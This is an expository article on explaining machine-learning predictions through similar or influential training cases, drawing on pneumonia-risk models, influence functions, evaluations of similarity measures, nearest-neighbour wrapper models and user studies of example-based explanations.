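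The graphs lose some of this advantage in a large model. The model for predicting returns to hospital used 3,956 features and had more than 4,000 graphs, too many to go through in the paper, so Caruana and colleagues picked three patients and showed the six graphs that added most to each one's risk. One patient had a 93% predicted chance of returning, largely because of 40 earlier hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year. Such explanations are easy to follow, but again cover one patient at a time, and a dangerous pattern could remain in a graph that nobody opens. Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the graphs by importance, for instance by the largest effect each has on any patient. That would help people find rare patterns with strong effects.

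The graphs also need features that mean something individually. The pneumonia data contained findings that someone had already read from chest X-rays, such as a collapsed lung, rather than the images themselves. A model that works from the image receives a brightness value for each pixel. A graph of risk against one pixel's brightness would be useless to a doctor, because the same shadow falls on different pixels in different patients. Words in a doctor's notes pose a similar problem, since "no sign of infection" and "sign of infection" differ by one short word. Caruana said only that the trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility had disappeared for "certain kinds of problems". Doctors can still compare two X-rays or two sets of notes directly, so similar cases remained a natural way to explain predictions from images and text.

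## 2016 to 2026: similar training cases as explanations of deep networks

In 2016, Lipton credited Caruana's 1999 paper with the idea of explaining a prediction by example and restated it for deep networks, which have many hidden layers. The method still finds a case's nearest neighbours by comparing hidden-layer activations. A doctor might learn that a network had called a tumour malignant because the tumour produced activations similar to those of certain other tumours. Language researchers were already using a similar method to see what a network had learned about a word, by listing the words closest to it in the network's internal representation.

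Lipton also warned that post-hoc explanations can mislead, especially if their designers adjust them to please users. He compared them to colleges' use of "leadership" to explain admissions decisions, which often disguises racial or gender discrimination. A list of similar patients could mislead in the same way if it looked sensible but had little to do with the prediction. To check for this, researchers first have to decide what the list should contain. It could contain the cases that the network represents in almost the same way as the query, as in Caruana's method, or the cases that changed the network's prediction during training.

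### Cases that changed the prediction

In 2017, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang proposed using influence functions to find the training cases that had changed a prediction. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, explain the calculation. It uses the network's loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. The influence of a training case x on a query q is the amount by which the loss on q would rise if the network had trained without x. Retraining once for every training case would take far too long, so a program estimates the answer from the finished network:

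influence(x, q) ≈ g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(x)

Here g is the gradient, which lists, for each weight in the network, the rate at which the loss on that case changes as the weight increases. The table H describes how the average training loss curves. The formula omits division by the number of training cases, which doesn't affect the ranking.

For example, an invented model with one adjustable number predicts the same hospital stay for everyone, 5 days, which is the average of 100 past patients. If the loss is half the squared error, the slope for each patient is the prediction minus the actual stay, and H is 1. The query patient stays 4 days, so their slope is 1. A past patient who stayed 10 days has a slope of −5, so their influence is −5 divided by 100, or −0.05. Actually removing this past patient lowers the loss on the query from 0.50 to 0.45, so including them had made the prediction worse.

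In this example, the case that helped the prediction most differs from the most similar case. A past patient who stayed 4 days, as the query patient did, has an influence of 0.01. One who stayed only 1 day has an influence of 0.04, because an extreme value lowers the average more.

The calculation also takes a lot of time and memory for real networks. For a network with 2.2 million weights, H would have nearly five trillion entries. Hanawa and colleagues left influence functions out of their tests on a network of that size because even an approximation took too long.

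### Three tests of similar cases

Hanawa and colleagues compared 14 ways of choosing a training case to show as an explanation, using two datasets each of images, text and numerical tables. They devised or borrowed three tests, which they called minimal requirements.

The randomization test checks whether the choice of training cases depends on what the network learned. It ranks all training cases by relevance to a query, first with the trained network and then with a network whose weights are random. The two rankings should be nearly uncorrelated. If they are almost the same, the explanation depends little on what the network learned.

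The identical-class test requires the top-ranked training case to belong to the class that the network predicted. It would be odd to tell a user that a picture shows a cat because it resembles a picture of a dog.

The identical-subclass test is harder. The researchers randomly divided the original classes into two groups, A and B, and trained a network to tell only the groups apart. If cats and frogs were both in group A, the top-ranked case for a cat still had to be a cat. The test counted only inputs that the network had assigned to the correct group.

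The table gives the average success rates for five of the measures. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors (lists of numbers), regardless of their magnitudes. It ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Relative influence is a version of the influence function that uses cosine similarity.

| Measure | Randomization | Identical class | Identical subclass |
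|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Distance in the last hidden layer | Passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Relative influence | Passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Distance in the last hidden layer is the closest of these to Caruana's method. It did well on the identical-class test, but counting it as passing the randomization test was generous, because the correlation was 0.62 on one of the numerical datasets. It was only 0.05 for a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

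Comparing activations in the last hidden layer did no better on the subclass test than comparing raw inputs. This is probably because that layer feeds directly into the output, so training does little to preserve differences there that don't affect the answer. Cosine similarity across all the hidden layers scored 0.738, but it failed the randomization test on some datasets.

A similarity measure can score low here without being flawed. If a network processes cats and frogs alike, a training image of a frog is a faithful explanation of its prediction for a cat. Hanawa and colleagues plotted the activations to check that their networks separated the subclasses, and found clear clusters in some datasets and vague ones in others. But the plots combined all the hidden layers, so the last layer might still not have separated the subclasses.

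The same loss would matter for pneumonia. A network might rate young, otherwise healthy patients as low risk, and rate asthmatic patients the same way because those in the training data had received aggressive care. If the last layer merged the two groups, a search for cases similar to an asthmatic patient could return healthy young survivors instead of the other asthmatic patients, whose cases might have shown the doctor the problem.

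Influence functions failed the tests because they returned a few training cases with very large gradients for many queries, whatever the query's class. The patient who stayed 1 day has the same advantage over the one who stayed 4. The tests check whether a method finds similar cases, which influence functions weren't designed to do, so the failure doesn't show that they measure influence badly.

### Why the best score may not suit medicine

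Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine similarity of gradients, which was the best of the 14 measures on both class tests. Its near-perfect score on the identical-class test is less impressive than it looks, because the measure uses the training cases' labels. For logistic regression they show that it splits into two parts:

cos(g(q), g(x)) = cos(r(q), r(x)) × cos(q, x)

The list r contains the model's error for each class. This error is the predicted probability minus 1 for the labelled class, and just the predicted probability for the others. The query has no known label, so the method uses its predicted class instead.

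Suppose a model gives a query probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for frog. Taking cat as the correct label, its errors are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A training picture labelled cat, with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, has errors of −0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which have a cosine of 0.98 with the query's errors. A training picture labelled dog, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, has errors of 0.1, −0.2 and 0.1, and the cosine is −0.65. The errors therefore count heavily against the dog picture, however much it looks like the query. Hanawa and colleagues found that this error term was important in a deep network too.

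With only two outcomes, the first part is always 1 for matching labels and −1 for different ones. If all the measurements lie between 0 and 1, the second part can't be negative. When a logistic regression model predicts survival, every past patient who survived would therefore rank above every past patient who died. The doctor would see only survivors, even for a patient with a 20% risk of death, although a fair sample of similar patients should include about one death in five. If a patient who died came first, the identical-class test would count that as a failure. The test makes sense for models that name objects in photographs, but it is poorly suited to models that estimate risk.

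The tests also involved no users, and Hanawa and colleagues acknowledge that the tests cover only limited aspects of faithfulness and of how convincing an explanation is. For example, a method that passes the randomization test produces rankings that depend on the network's weights, but those rankings can still misrepresent how the network reached its answer.

### Letting the neighbours make the prediction

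Su and colleagues avoid part of this problem by changing what makes the prediction. In their "wrapper box", a language model trains as usual, and a program then saves the activations of its last hidden layer for every training text. For a new text, the program finds the k nearest neighbours by activations and predicts their most common label. The neighbours are therefore the actual basis for the prediction. Su and colleagues say that the neighbours explain the wrapper's decision and not the original network's, which may be different.

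They tested the method with seven language models on two tasks, detecting toxic statements and judging whether one sentence follows from another. In the main comparison, which covers three of the models, the originals were between 81% and 92% accurate. Switching these three to nearest neighbours shows which cases decided the answer, and it changed accuracy by less than one percentage point (between −0.77 and +0.96).

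The largest of these gains was on toxic statements, where the wrapper around one model was 0.96 points more accurate, but its recall, the share of toxic statements it caught, fell by 5.63 points. A pneumonia model could likewise become more accurate overall while missing more of the patients who die.

Su and colleagues also counted how many training cases they had to remove to reverse a prediction. The median was 211 for toxic statements and 77.5 for the sentence task. When the nearest cases disappear, others with the same label usually take their place, so a handful of neighbours on a screen will rarely be decisive. (The network had already learned its activations from the removed cases, and the experiment left those activations unchanged.)

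If k is too large for a user to read every neighbour, Su and colleagues suggest showing fewer. When the closest few don't match the prediction, they suggest choosing close neighbours that mostly do. This would make the explanation look consistent, but it would hide a mismatch that a doctor should know about.

Ye, Leake and colleagues (2025) go further in *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor* by training the network and the neighbour search together. Their model was 68.8% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 68.9% for an ordinary network of similar design. They have not yet formally evaluated whether people find it easier to understand.

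With either method, a doctor could see which past patients a prediction was based on, but not why the network had placed them close to the new patient.

### Adding up every training case

Yan and colleagues fit a linear model to a network's activations and give each training case a coefficient, approximating a vote among past cases that an ordinary network does not take. They first tested this in an artificial setting where 20 remembered cases determined the right answers. They trained a network on 500 problems from this setting and calculated how much each problem contributed to the network's choices. They compared these contributions with reference contributions based on a known rule of similarity.

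The correlation was 0.600, and about 17 of the 30 problems with the largest contributions were the same on both lists. Influence scores calculated from the same linear model had a correlation of −0.023, although they measure something else. The 0.600 is encouraging, but Yan and colleagues calculated the reference from the 500 training problems, not from the 20 cases that had generated the answers. The correlation therefore shows agreement with a sensible reference, which is a weaker result than recovering the true cause of each decision.

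Yan and colleagues' second setting was closer to real use. Networks chose low, medium or high bids in an electricity market, using real demand data and constructed payoffs. Yan and colleagues examined 250 inputs, and every one had at least one training case with a negative coefficient. On average, about 44% of the coefficients were negative, so nobody could sensibly present the coefficients to a user as the relevance of past cases.

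A short list can also mislead when its coefficients are all positive. In one example, the linear model scored a low bid 7.99 higher than a medium one. Yan and colleagues list three cases that supported this choice and three that opposed it. Together the six contributed −0.70, so a user who saw only them would expect the medium bid to score higher. The other 13,426 training cases contributed 8.70, which determined the result. This is a single example, but it shows that a prediction can depend on thousands of small contributions, too many to show a user.

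### Do similar cases help people?

A list of cases could help a doctor make better decisions even if it left out most of what went into a prediction. Su and colleagues cite several studies in which people preferred other kinds of explanation to past cases, but object that none of the systems in those studies showed the cases that had produced the prediction. This defence is weak because a user looking at five records can't tell whether they produced the prediction, and Su and colleagues haven't tested wrapper boxes on users.

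The most relevant medical experiment is Tschandl and colleagues' *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), in which clinicians diagnosed images of skin lesions, first alone and then with help from a neural network. In some cases they saw the network's probability for each diagnosis, and in others they saw similar images with known diagnoses. The probabilities made the clinicians more accurate, but the similar images did not. This is evidence against using similar images in place of a prediction. However, Caruana proposed showing similar cases alongside the prediction, and the experiment didn't test whether the images help a doctor who has already seen the probabilities.

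Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Comparables XAI*, studied a different use of examples, borrowed from property valuation. An estate agent values a house by starting from the prices of similar houses and adjusting them for differences such as floor area. Zhang and colleagues' program makes these adjustments one feature at a time by following an AI model's predictions.

In one illustration, a similar house had sold for $600,000. Reducing its floor area from 1,180 to 910 square feet to match the target house took off $76,800. Better condition added $2,800, and being 0.05 miles closer to the city centre added $44,800, for a final estimate of about $571,000. A user can question each step, and has good reason to question adding $44,800 for 0.05 miles. But the steps follow the model only roughly. They lower the price by about $29,000 in total, while the model's predictions for the two houses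 differ by about $50,000.

The researchers recruited 330 people online to estimate house prices or salaries. Each person saw one of four kinds of explanation: similar examples alone, examples with a straight-line formula fitted to them, examples with straight-line adjustments, or examples with the step-by-step adjustments. The number of examples varied from one to four. Participants gave a range they were 90% sure contained the true value, and the researchers used its midpoint as the estimate.

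People who saw the step-by-step adjustments made smaller errors and gave narrower ranges than the other three groups, which performed about equally well. Errors also fell when people saw two examples instead of one, but rose again when they saw four instead of three. Every group saw examples, so the study didn't test whether examples are better than none. The results do suggest that people have difficulty working out how differences between cases affect the prediction, and that showing them the model's answer helps.

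Interviews with 25 students before the main study revealed another use for examples. The screen showed the model's prediction for each similar case beside the true value, and one participant who noticed that the predictions were all too low raised their own estimate for the new case. A doctor could do the same if the system showed each past patient's predicted risk and outcome. Risk would be harder to check than price, however, because one patient's survival doesn't show that a predicted risk of 20% was wrong.

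Zhang and colleagues suggest that their method could also explain disease risk scores. For an asthmatic patient with pneumonia, the program might start from a similar past patient without asthma and show that adding asthma *lowers* the predicted risk. A doctor could object to that step, as the doctors on the original project objected to the asthma rule. But the step would appear only if the past patient didn't have asthma, and a search for the most similar patients may well return only asthmatics.
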